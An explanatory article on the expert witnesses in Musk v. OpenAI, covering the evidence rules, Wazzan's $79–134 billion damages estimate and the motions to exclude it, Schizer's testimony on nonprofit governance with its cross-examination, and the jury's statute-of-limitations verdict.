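# Expert witnesses in Musk v. OpenAI

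## The lawsuit, the experts and the rules for their evidence

*Musk v. Altman* is a federal lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, of turning a charity into a business. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI, Inc. in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop artificial intelligence for the good of humanity. Musk gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though some press reports put the sum at $45 million. He left its board in February 2018. In March 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, announced a commercial affiliate, the OpenAI for-profit, which later raised billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors. The 2025 recapitalization, a restructuring completed that October, turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation,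 whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It also set the ownership stakes of the nonprofit, Microsoft and the other investors.

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed the federal case on August 5 of that year. The defendants at trial were OpenAI, Altman (its chief executive), Brockman (its president) and Microsoft. The judge was Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in Oakland. Musk told the jurors that the case was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." OpenAI answered that nobody had promised him it would always be a nonprofit, that he knew this, and that he sued because he could not control the company himself.

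Three of Musk's claims reached the jury. The first, breach of charitable trust, was that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had taken money given for a stated charitable purpose and used it for another. The second, unjust enrichment, was that they had made profits the law should not let them keep. The third was that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach of trust, and it could succeed only if the first claim did.

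The fraud claims remained in the case until Friday, April 24, 2026, the last working day before jury selection. In January Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss them without a trial, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a running history of the suit. By April 21 Musk had agreed in court filings to drop two fraud claims, MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reported, and the judge approved that Friday. Musk said he wanted to "streamline the case for trial." Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), a post on a blog about AI litigation, notes that Musk had stopped asking for compensation and that the judge had ruled he could not seek punitive damages without it, so he had less to gain from a fraud verdict. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of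 trial*, counted two surviving claims out of the 26 in his November 2024 complaint, not counting the claim against Microsoft.

### Two phases and an advisory jury

Gonzalez Rogers had earlier indicated that she would not divide the trial. On April 17, ten days before jury selection, she split it into two phases, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported. Nine jurors would hear whether the defendants had done wrong, and the judge alone would then decide the remedies. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and the 2025 recapitalization undone. He also wanted disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up gains regardless of what the plaintiff lost. His economist, C. Paul Wazzan, had put those gains at $79 billion to $134 billion, according to a January filing cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages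 From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). By trial, Musk was asking that the money go to the nonprofit.

The jury was advisory, so the judge could adopt or reject its verdict. Federal judges may use such juries for claims in equity, a branch of law that covers trusts and that English courts handled for centuries without jurors. Gonzalez Rogers said that she would very likely follow the verdict, according to Local News Matters. She also gave Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft a fixed number of hours each, and court staff tracked how much each had used. The time a side spent on an expert therefore left it less time for other witnesses.

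Splitting the trial into phases determined which experts the jurors would hear. The liability phase covered how charities are supposed to behave and how dangerous AI might be, while the judge would decide the size of the defendants' gains.

### What a retained expert does

Ordinary witnesses mostly tell a court what they saw, heard or did. Experts may use their training and experience to give opinions about events they had no part in. In American civil cases, each side usually finds and pays its own experts. An expert studies the documents and writes a report, which under the federal rules must set out every opinion, the facts and data behind it, and the expert's qualifications and pay. Lawyers for the other side then question the expert under oath in a deposition, which is recorded in a transcript and takes place without the judge. They can also hire a rebuttal expert to answer the report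 and ask the judge to exclude some or all of the opinions. The remaining opinions are presented at trial, either as live testimony with cross-examination or, as with two of the defense economists in the remedies phase, first in writing.

Lawyers' ethics rules forbid paying experts based on the result, so experts normally charge by the hour. The pay still matters when reading their evidence, because a party can choose not to call an expert whose conclusions it dislikes. Courts therefore hear opinions already selected by the side that benefits from them.

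### The rules for admission

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert opinion. Gonzalez Rogers applied it on March 25 in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California that decided the challenges to the experts. She summarized the test as requiring a qualified witness and a relevant, reliable opinion. Under the full rule, the expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact. The opinion must also rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

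The judge's role as gatekeeper comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Until then, many courts had asked only whether a method was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court told judges to examine the method themselves and suggested some questions: whether the theory can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether other specialists accept it. A request to exclude an expert as unreliable is now called a Daubert motion. In 1999 the Court extended the gatekeeping duty to experts who are not scientists and let judges choose which questions fit. This mattered in Musk's case because nobody can state an error rate for a professor's account of how charities customarily work, or for one economist's view of what a founder's early help was worth.

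An amendment that took effect in December 2023 made explicit that the side offering an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets each requirement. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial judges in California, held that no presumption favors admitting expert opinions. The case was *Engilis v. Monsanto*, a suit over whether the weedkiller Roundup had caused a man's cancer. If the side offering the expert has not met its burden, the judge must exclude the opinion rather than let the jury resolve the doubt.

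Gonzalez Rogers cited *Engilis*, but only for the narrower point that a judge may test an expert's reasoning for reliability. For much of the rest, she relied on older Ninth Circuit cases that treated many faults in an expert's work as questions of weight, meaning that the other side exposes them in cross-examination and the jury decides how much the opinion is worth. The line between faults that justify exclusion and faults left to the jury is not obvious. The committee behind the 2023 amendment had complained that some courts were wrongly treating insufficient facts and misapplied methods as questions of weight, which suggests that a stricter judge could have excluded more. But trial judges have broad discretion here, as she noted in the order, and appeals courts do not often overturn their rulings on experts. She also issued the order three weeks before she divided the trial, when she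 still assumed that jurors would weigh Wazzan's figures.

Rule 403 applies to all evidence, including expert testimony. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Lawyers usually raise it in a motion in limine, a request made before trial to keep certain evidence from the jury. Microsoft filed one to bar questions to its economist, Jonathan Arnold, about his past litigation over family matters. Gonzalez Rogers granted it, finding that the litigation had no bearing on his qualifications or opinions and that the questions could mislead the jury. The rule also lets a judge exclude repetitive evidence. Musk argued that OpenAI's three experts on nonprofits would duplicate one another and that OpenAI should have to choose one. The judge refused because she had already set time limits and neither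 side could dictate how the other used its hours.

### The experts

At least ten experts worked on the case, three for Musk and seven for the defendants. Compass Lexecon (2026), an economic consulting firm that the defense hired, describes the work of Ilya Strebulaev, Daniel Hemel, Somesh Jha and Arnold. The firm was celebrating a client's victory, but it is specific about who filed what. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the nonprofit experts' posts and proposed subjects of testimony, which it took from court filings. The evidence on live testimony comes from press coverage by The Mendocino Voice (2026) for David Schizer, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* for Stuart Russell, and Local News Matters for Hemel, John Coates and Louis Dudney.

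| Expert | Retained by | Post | Subject | Form of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. Paul Wazzan | Musk | Financial economist with his own venture capital firm | Gains of OpenAI and Microsoft attributable to Musk | Report and deposition; the verdict cut short the remedies phase, where his subject belonged |
| David Schizer | Musk | Professor and former dean, Columbia Law School | Customs and governance of nonprofits | Live testimony |
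| Stuart Russell | Musk | Professor of computer science, University of California, Berkeley | Power and risks of AI | Live testimony |
| Ilya Strebulaev | OpenAI | Professor of finance, Stanford Graduate School of Business | Economics of OpenAI's restructurings; rebuttal of Wazzan | Reports, deposition and written testimony for the remedies phase |
| Daniel Hemel | OpenAI | Professor of law, New York University | Nonprofits and their for-profit affiliates; rebuttal of Schizer | Reports, deposition and live testimony |
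| Somesh Jha | OpenAI | Professor of computer science, University of Wisconsin-Madison | Rebuttal on AI safety risks | Report and deposition |
| Peter Frumkin | OpenAI | Director, Gradel Institute of Charity, Oxford; chair in social policy, University of Pennsylvania | Nonprofits that adopt hybrid models | Proposed for live testimony; not among the experts OpenAI called on the last day |
| John C. Coates IV | OpenAI | Professor of law and economics, Harvard Law School | Rebuttal of Schizer on governance and deals | Live testimony |
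| Louis Dudney | OpenAI | Forensic accountant | How OpenAI spent Musk's donations | Live testimony |
| Jonathan Arnold | Microsoft | Senior consultant, Compass Lexecon | Rebuttal of Wazzan on Microsoft's gains | Report, deposition and written testimony for the remedies phase |

Hemel, Coates and Dudney all appeared on the final day of liability testimony, so the last experts the jurors heard were OpenAI's.

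### The verdict and the appeal

The jury began deliberating on Monday, May 18, 2026, after 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, by the count in Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. The judge opened the remedies phase the same day without the jurors present. After deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late.

The verdict form had eight questions, starting with the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, as MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) had reported three days earlier. Gonzalez Rogers had told the jury to apply a limit of three years to breach of charitable trust and two years to unjust enrichment. Local News Matters gave the cut-off dates, counted back from the filing of the federal suit, as August 5, 2021 and August 5, 2022. The jurors found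 that both claims were filed too late, and the claim against Microsoft failed along with the charitable trust claim. They answered no other questions on the form, according to The Decoder (2026). The jury therefore did not decide whether anyone had breached a trust, or rule on OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands," which Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* says was based on Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a rival business.

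Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, which ended the remedies phase. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit and called the outcome a "calendar technicality." He also wrote that the judge had used the jury "as a fig leaf," as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said that he respected the decision but saw strong grounds for appeal. A party normally can't appeal until the trial court has disposed of every claim in a suit, and some of Musk's were still pending, so Molo planned to ask for permission to appeal sooner. The judge suggested that the appeal could be difficult,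 according to Fortune (2026). The question of when Musk learned of the alleged breach is largely factual, and appeals courts defer heavily to a trial court's findings of fact. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that on May 26 Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal, along with a possible second phase in the trial court on his antitrust claims.

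## C. Paul Wazzan's estimate of $79 billion to $134 billion

Musk's lawyers hired C. Paul Wazzan to estimate, in dollars, what OpenAI and Microsoft had gained from Musk's early help. Wazzan is a managing director at Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm, and specializes in economics for lawsuits. *Curriculum Vitae* (Wazzan, 2025) lists nearly 100 depositions and more than a dozen trials. He also invests seed money in technology startups through his own venture capital firm. The defendants disputed his analysis but never his qualifications.

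Wazzan assumed that the defendants had done wrong and estimated how much of OpenAI's present value he could trace to Musk. He called the result "wrongful gains" and did not try to measure what Musk had lost.

### The calculation

Wazzan multiplied the current value of the OpenAI for-profit by the nonprofit's share of it, then multiplied the result by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. Musk set out this method in a notice of remedies on January 16, 2026, and OpenAI (2026) summarized it in a response to a later version of that notice.

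Wazzan valued the for-profit at $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation in the fall of 2025, according to The Information. The nonprofit's 26.2% stake was therefore worth $131 billion. Wazzan credited Musk with 50% to 75% of that. Half of $131 billion is $65.5 billion, which is his low figure for OpenAI.

Wazzan's high figure does not follow from the same inputs. *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI's attempt to exclude Musk's damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives his maximum as $109.43 billion, but 75% of $131 billion is $98.25 billion. At 75%, the higher figure requires the nonprofit's stake to be worth about $145.9 billion, which means either a share of 29.2% or a company worth about $557 billion. OpenAI's summary of the formula does not account for the difference of about $11 billion.

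For Microsoft, Wazzan assumed that 26.2% of the company's gains on its investments in the for-profit should go back to the nonprofit, and he credited Musk with 50% to 75% of that share. This added between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion to his estimate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Those figures and percentages imply that Microsoft had gained about $102 billion at the low end and $128 billion at the high end. Microsoft owned 27% of the for-profit, PYMNTS reported, and 27% of $500 billion is $135 billion, so Wazzan probably subtracted something, perhaps the cash Microsoft had put in.

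| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the for-profit | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Nonprofit's stake at 26.2% | $131 billion | $131 billion |
| Part credited to Musk | 50% | 75% |
| Result of the multiplication | $65.5 billion | $98.25 billion |
| Wazzan's figure for OpenAI | $65.5 billion | $109.4 billion |
| Wazzan's figure for Microsoft | $13.3 billion | $25.1 billion |
| Total | $78.8 billion | $134.5 billion |

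The totals fall between whole billions, so some news stories began the range at $78 billion and others ended it at $135 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026), the defendants' lawyers complained that Musk wanted up to 2,900 times what he had put in. That ratio fits the OpenAI part of the estimate alone, $109.43 billion divided by $38 million.

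### Where the 50% to 75% came from

Anyone could check the valuation and the ownership share against outside sources. The percentage credited to Musk was Wazzan's own judgment, and nearly all of the dispute was about that percentage. He gave four reasons for it.

One factor in Wazzan's estimate was Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before Musk left the board in 2018. Wazzan treated Musk's donations as seed funding, which he considered more important to OpenAI's success than money it received once established. Startup investors reason similarly, since those who invest early take the most risk and so usually get a larger share of the company per dollar.

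He also used a draft ownership table from 2017 that showed how much of a new for-profit company each founder might own. The founders, including Musk, were discussing such a company at the time, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*. Musk's lawyers described the table as a proposal by Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, and Wazzan took it as a sign of how the founders saw Musk's contribution.

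Wazzan used Musk's stake in xAI, the AI company Musk started in 2023, as a comparison. He observed that Musk tends to own a large part of the companies he helps found and run.

Wazzan's remaining ground was Musk's nonfinancial help. He credited Musk with giving technical guidance and business advice, and with recruiting important staff, including Sutskever and the researcher Durk Kingma.

### The motion to exclude his opinions

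On January 16 the defendants filed a Daubert motion against four of Wazzan's opinions: the 50% to 75% estimate and the three that used it to calculate gains. Musk opposed the motion, and the defendants replied on February 6 in OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), which Microsoft's lawyers also signed. They quoted heavily from Wazzan's deposition and Musk's opposing brief, choosing passages that supported their argument. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on March 25.

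The defendants argued that Wazzan had chosen convenient comparisons and could not explain why. His report cited Musk's ownership of five companies, but his estimate used only xAI, where Musk's stake was largest. Musk's lawyers replied that founding an AI startup was more relevant than running an electric car company. They also said that Wazzan had followed accepted principles of finance and that the defendants had not named any factor he should have added. The defendants answered that Wazzan himself had never given the explanation about AI startups. He had also admitted in his deposition that the step of crediting Musk with a percentage would not appear in a textbook.

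They had a good precedent too, because Gonzalez Rogers had decided it. In 2022, in an antitrust case over Apple's App Store, she excluded an expert who had estimated what commission Apple would have charged without its alleged monopoly. She found that he had "cherry-picked from a few data points" and had no equation or analysis to support his number.

She was more lenient this time. In her March order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that the lack of an accepted method was not decisive, given how unusual the facts were and how people value Silicon Valley startups. She noted that Wazzan had cited financial literature and drawn on his experience of seed funding. She held that cherry-picking affected the weight of his testimony, not whether the jury could hear it. She did not discuss the Apple ruling.

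Wazzan never said how much each factor contributed to the range. When a lawyer asked what portion of the 50% to 75% came from Musk's donations, he said all of it. Asked whether that left nothing for the non-monetary help, he replied, "All of it is attributed to all of it," and added that he had not separated the two. Musk's lawyers argued that the factors reinforced one another and that Wazzan had analyzed each in detail. Gonzalez Rogers agreed that his report explained why each factor was relevant and how they led to the range.

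This is the least satisfying part of her order. Wazzan's report may have explained each factor, but his deposition answers suggest he could not explain how he combined them. Without weights, nobody could recalculate the range if one factor turned out to be wrong.

At least one factor was weak. The founders never agreed on the 2017 table, which concerned a company that did not yet exist. It assumed that Musk would invest $100 million and become much more involved in OpenAI, neither of which happened. Musk's lawyers pointed out that the table also assumed future investments by the other founders, but that somewhat helps the defendants, because it means the percentages depended partly on money nobody paid. The xAI comparison had a similar weakness, because Wazzan did not know how much Musk had invested in that company or whether he held an executive post there.

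Musk's lawyers proposed that if the judge excluded the ownership table and the xAI stake, Wazzan should still be able to testify about the rest. The defendants objected that he had built one range from all four factors and had called the ownership stakes "particularly relevant." The judge allowed all four factors, so she did not have to decide whether he could testify about only some of them.

Wazzan had written that he needed to compare Musk's contributions with those of others. In his deposition, he conceded that he had not calculated a share for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the employees. "The other guys would reside in the piece that's left over," he said. His report credited Musk with recruiting Kingma, but Wazzan did not know who Kingma was.

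Musk's lawyers said that a share of donations is inherently comparative, and that Wazzan had accounted for employees when he valued their interest in the for-profit. The defendants replied that employees had also added value before the for-profit existed, which Wazzan accepted. Gonzalez Rogers sided with Musk, finding that the report did contain a comparison and citing four paragraphs of it. According to OpenAI, Wazzan argued in two of those paragraphs that early donations mattered more than later ones. A comparison of donations can't show how much of OpenAI's value came from Musk's money and how much from the scientists who built its models.

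The defendants said that Wazzan had done no causal analysis, because he treated everything they gained after 2019 as wrongful without linking any of it to a particular wrong. He also had no way to divide his figure if the jury upheld only some of Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers answered that his estimate would still help jurors divide it. The judge's reasoning is stronger on this point. Damages experts may assume that the other side is liable and that its conduct caused the gains, because the plaintiff has to prove those things through other witnesses. Jurors may also accept only part of an expert's testimony. She added that Wazzan's approach matched the remedy Musk sought, disgorgement, which depends on what a wrongdoer gained.

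The defendants later objected more broadly that Wazzan treated Musk as if he were a shareholder. They said Wazzan was estimating an interest that Musk "does not have, but would like to have," because donors to a nonprofit own no part of it and expect no return.

### Microsoft's separate motion

Microsoft filed its own motion to exclude Wazzan's opinions about its gains. It argued that he had never worked out which gains came from Microsoft's alleged misconduct rather than OpenAI's. Wazzan said in his deposition that this was unnecessary because he had assumed liability.

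The dispute depended on what aiding and abetting means. Microsoft said that a company that helps someone else do wrong owes only the gains connected to its help. Musk said that Wazzan did not have to separate those gains from the rest because the claim was for secondary liability, in which the helper answers for the main wrongdoer's acts. Both sides cited *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), a California case in which investors had bought shares in a company whose founders had violated their duties to the plaintiff. The court allowed disgorgement of the investors' profits on those shares. Gonzalez Rogers sided with Musk and denied the motion. She left the jury to decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had caused harm.

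The judge did not resolve the complaint about double counting. The defendants argued that Wazzan's formula for OpenAI already covered all the gains he could attribute to Musk, so adding a share of Microsoft's gains counted the same thing twice. Musk's lawyers said Wazzan had explained the basis for adding that share, but the defendants said he had only stated it. The judge wrote that Musk could not recover twice and that the court could deal with any overlap after the trial. Until then, she regarded the two amounts as options, which makes it unsafe to treat $134 billion as a single sum that the defendants might owe.

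### Admitted but not believed

At a hearing on March 13, Gonzalez Rogers called Wazzan's report weak. She said jurors would realize that he was "pulling these numbers out of the air," according to The Information. When Musk's lawyer mentioned the 50% to 75% estimate, she interrupted with "or 2%." At 2%, Wazzan's formula for OpenAI gives $2.6 billion, still almost 70 times what Musk donated.

The judge let Wazzan testify anyway because, as she wrote in the order, the issue was whether his method was unreliable or his facts insufficient, not whether she agreed with him. Her remark about the jury suggests that she trusted jurors to see the weaknesses with help from cross-examination. According to Bloomberg, she had also said at the hearing that the jury's finding on damages would probably be only advisory and that she would set the amount. An inflated estimate was therefore less dangerous than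 in an ordinary jury trial, though she did not give this as a reason in the order.

Other judges might well have excluded the 50% to 75% estimate. Musk's lawyers had argued for a presumption in favor of expert testimony, but the Ninth Circuit had rejected that presumption the year before. The defendants' complaint about the missing weights was also about the method, not just how convincing the result was.

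### The switch to the nonprofit

Soon after the hearing, Musk wrote on X that he would "in no way enrich myself," as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says He Won't Profit From OpenAI Lawsuit* reported. This was a change from the January notice, under which Musk himself would have received the money. At the hearing, the judge had asked Musk's lawyer whether Musk was seeking the same remedy on every claim, and the lawyer had said yes.

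On April 7, less than three weeks before jury selection, Musk (2026) asked in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* that all the gains, including Microsoft's, go to the OpenAI nonprofit. He wanted Altman and Brockman to hand over their equity and other personal benefits. He also wanted an order holding OpenAI to safety-first development and open research, which the court would enforce in future product releases and deals.

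Wazzan prepared his estimate before Musk asked for the money to go to the OpenAI nonprofit. In his deposition, he said that all of the OpenAI gains he had calculated belonged to the nonprofit, and that if Musk won, "some portion of their economic interests would transfer to Musk." The nonprofit, a defendant, would have paid that money. Under Musk's later request, it would have paid the largest part of the estimate, $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion, to itself.

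Wazzan had not measured the gains that Musk now wanted to recover. He had testified that he had not analyzed wrongful profits for any other OpenAI defendant, so his estimate did not cover Altman or Brockman. Only his Microsoft figure could still be used as an amount to transfer to the nonprofit, and it would need adjusting. Wazzan had reduced it to the 50% to 75% that he credited to Musk, which had no obvious purpose if Musk was not going to receive the money. Without that reduction, his figures for Microsoft would be about $27 billion to $33 billion.

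OpenAI objected on April 10 that Musk had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued and was ambushing the defendants. It also argued that he had no right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf because the judge had dismissed his derivative claims, which seek money for an organization instead of the person suing. Musk relied on a California law that lets a plaintiff with standing ask a court to remedy a breach of charitable trust. He also pointed out that in January he had reserved the right to seek an injunction after trial. That is a fair answer to the charge that his request for court orders was entirely new, but it does not explain how Wazzan's figures could support the new request for money.

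This remained unsettled at the end of the liability phase. Local News Matters reported before deliberations began that Musk had yet to explain how the money would reach "the OpenAI charity." Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* still reported that he was seeking as much as $134 billion, now for the nonprofit.

After the verdict, Fortune put the request at $150 billion, which is above Wazzan's maximum of $134 billion. The amended notice names no sum. The $150 billion figure could reflect a higher valuation of OpenAI, because Wazzan's estimate rises in proportion to the company's value. With everything else unchanged, it would require a valuation of about $558 billion. The figure may also be a loose rounding.

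### The rebuttal experts and the hearing on May 18

Ilya Strebulaev, a Stanford finance professor, responded to Wazzan for OpenAI, and Jonathan Arnold responded for Microsoft. Compass Lexecon describes their assignments but not their arguments. In the dispute over the Daubert motion, Musk's lawyers complained that the defense experts had offered no quantitative method for valuing his non-monetary help. The defendants did not deny this but replied that providing one was not their experts' job. They were legally right, because Musk had to show that his expert's method was reliable. But the judge would have had no competing figure for that part of Musk's contribution.

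Both men had submitted written testimony, but the verdict ended the remedies phase on its first day, May 18. Gonzalez Rogers had not yet decided how much Musk's early help was worth or whether the nonprofit could be both the payer and the recipient.

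## David Schizer and OpenAI's experts on how nonprofits are run

Musk called David Schizer, a professor and former dean at Columbia Law School, to show that OpenAI had not behaved like a charity. Schizer testified on May 7, 2026. He specializes in nonprofit management and taxation, and had spent three years as chief executive of a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. He had never testified as an expert before. Piedmont Exedra reported that he charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 from the case so far.

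Lawyers call this kind of evidence testimony on customs and practices. Experts generally may not tell the jury what the law requires, which is the judge's job. Schizer could describe what well-run charities normally do, so that jurors could compare OpenAI with them, but whether a board followed custom does not determine whether it broke the law. Musk also had to prove that he had given his money for a particular purpose, and evidence about other charities could not establish that.

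### Schizer's testimony

Schizer began by explaining that a business pursues profits, while a nonprofit pursues a mission and has no owners. Its directors owe it duties of care, loyalty and fidelity to that mission. They oversee the people who manage it day to day, and one of their most important jobs is choosing and evaluating the chief executive. If they decide the chief executive is not advancing the mission, they may fire him. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week.

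Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked Schizer to assume facts that Molo hoped to prove through other witnesses, and to say how a charity's board would normally respond. Jurors had heard from some of those witnesses the same day, when Musk's lawyers played recorded depositions of Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire Altman. McCauley said the directors had seriously doubted whether they could believe Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra.

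Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point earlier that day about a different release. According to AIChief's *Musk’s lawsuit puts OpenAI’s safety to the test*, she described how Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think that model was dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to have reliable habits before its models became more powerful.

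Schizer also said that a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. "You don't want to be known as a liar," he said of one of Molo's hypotheticals, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. His opinions on Altman depended on assumptions, some of which came from directors whose own conduct had been imperfect. According to Toner's deposition, the board fired Altman without hearing his side or Brockman's. A board that owes its charity care would normally want to hear both sides first, so Schizer's standards could also count against Musk's own witnesses.

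His other topics were contracts, dealings with affiliates and the independence of directors. These overlap when a charity controls a business. If the people negotiating for the charity also run the business or own part of it, they may have little reason to get the charity a good price. Charities usually leave the decision to directors with no stake in the deal, and often pay for an outside valuation. McCauley had testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was overseeing the for-profit.

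Schizer spent much of his time on two deals in which, he said, the nonprofit gave up significant value without adequately evaluating what it got in return. He also questioned whether the deals were fair to the nonprofit. In 2023, Microsoft invested $10 billion and received a larger financial stake and claim on future revenue. The 2025 recapitalization restructured that stake and expanded Microsoft's claim to revenue if OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

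### The cross-examination

Randall Jackson cross-examined Schizer for OpenAI. (Piedmont Exedra called him one of Microsoft's lawyers, but OpenAI's April filing lists him as one of OpenAI's.) He attacked Schizer for knowing nothing about AI and being unable to value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit's board is responsible for.

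That answer works for safety reviews and for honesty with the board, but less well for the Microsoft deals. Schizer could fault the directors for not finding out what they were giving up, but without a value for the intellectual property, he had little basis for saying they gave up too much.

Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit was now worth an estimated $200 billion. Wazzan had put it at $131 billion, and the difference presumably reflects a rise in OpenAI's valuation. Jackson asked whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that it could have had more money if the board had done its job, which addressed whether the nonprofit had received what it was owed rather than whether it had enough.

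Jackson also brought up Columbia, which takes in about $2 billion from hospital operations and more than $1 billion in tuition, and has a $16 billion endowment. He asked whether that meant the university had strayed from education and research. Field and Lopatto had found the cross-examination weak until then and thought this line of questioning was more effective. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a charity shouldn't earn a lot of money. But Schizer's complaint was about how much of OpenAI's value had gone to other people, and Columbia has no shareholders who take part of its surplus.

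### Microsoft's conduct and the 2025 recapitalization

In her March order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers barred Schizer from testifying about Microsoft's conduct in its dealings with OpenAI, though he could still criticize the nonprofit's directors for what they accepted from Microsoft. Musk conceded that Microsoft's conduct was outside Schizer's report and that he had not planned to ask about it. Schizer's testimony therefore did not directly support Musk's claim that Microsoft aided and abetted the breach. Microsoft's executives later testified that they had investigated OpenAI carefully before investing and had found no agreement with Musk about a for-profit subsidiary.

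Schizer had also said in his deposition that his "concern is not this transaction itself," referring to the 2025 recapitalization, but "earlier" restructurings. That testimony became awkward for Musk on April 7, when he asked the court "most fundamentally" to unwind OpenAI's conversion and restructuring as a public benefit corporation. Three days later, OpenAI quoted the deposition in response and added that Musk had known the planned terms in September 2025 and had neither tried to stop the deal nor amended his complaint after it closed on October 28.

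A judge asked to undo the 2025 recapitalization would want to know what was wrong with it, and Schizer, Musk's own expert, had said that his concern lay elsewhere. Reversing only the recapitalization would also have brought back the structure that troubled him, which the earlier restructurings had produced. But Musk asked for a broader remedy, with OpenAI restored to "a bona fide public charity." OpenAI also quoted only a few words of the deposition. Schizer may have thought that the earlier deals did most of the damage and that the recapitalization made it worse. Still, his criticism of the recapitalization at trial went further than the words OpenAI quoted.

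It also caused Musk a problem with Judge Gonzalez Rogers. At the pretrial conference in March, Molo had told her that he would mention the recapitalization without going into much detail. She then ruled that OpenAI's witnesses could tell jurors that it had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not that neither had objected. The week after Schizer testified, OpenAI asked to introduce the attorneys general's conclusions, because an expert had discussed the recapitalization and the removal of the cap on investors' profits had come up. "We're in mud," Gonzalez Rogers said, according to Field and Lopatto. She had based her ruling on Molo's statement that the recapitalization was not a focus of the trial, and she could not understand why he had made it. OpenAI had not objected while the expert was testifying.

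### OpenAI's experts

Before trial, Musk called OpenAI's three nonprofit experts "needlessly cumulative." According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, OpenAI responded by dividing the subject among them. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, would cover for-profit affiliates and the licensing of intellectual property. Peter Frumkin, who studies philanthropy and works with nonprofit managers, would cover the broader trend toward hybrid organizations, which charities adopt to raise capital, attract talented staff and reach customers. John Coates of Harvard Law School would testify only in rebuttal. Hemel's and Frumkin's subjects seem to overlap, since both would have told jurors that charities often use businesses. Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's motion without deciding whether the testimony overlapped.

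Hemel, Coates and the accountant Louis Dudney testified on May 13, but Frumkin did not. The jurors therefore heard one OpenAI expert on nonprofit customs and another on Schizer's mistakes, which is close to what Musk had asked for. Daily Journal's *Microsoft CTO testifies as OpenAI defense rests in Musk lawsuit* (2026) called the day a "rapid-fire final day of testimony," and most of the witnesses were brief.

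Compass Lexecon says Hemel was asked to compare OpenAI's restructurings and its partnership with Microsoft to the customs of large American charities. He found that 92% of the 100 largest had for-profit subsidiaries, Local News Matters reported. He called such affiliates "very much the norm" and charged $1,750 an hour, according to AIChief's *NYU Law Prof David Hemel Takes Expert Witness Stand*, which gets his first name wrong. The 92% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts a hospital system with a small for-profit pharmacy the same as a charity whose affiliate is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

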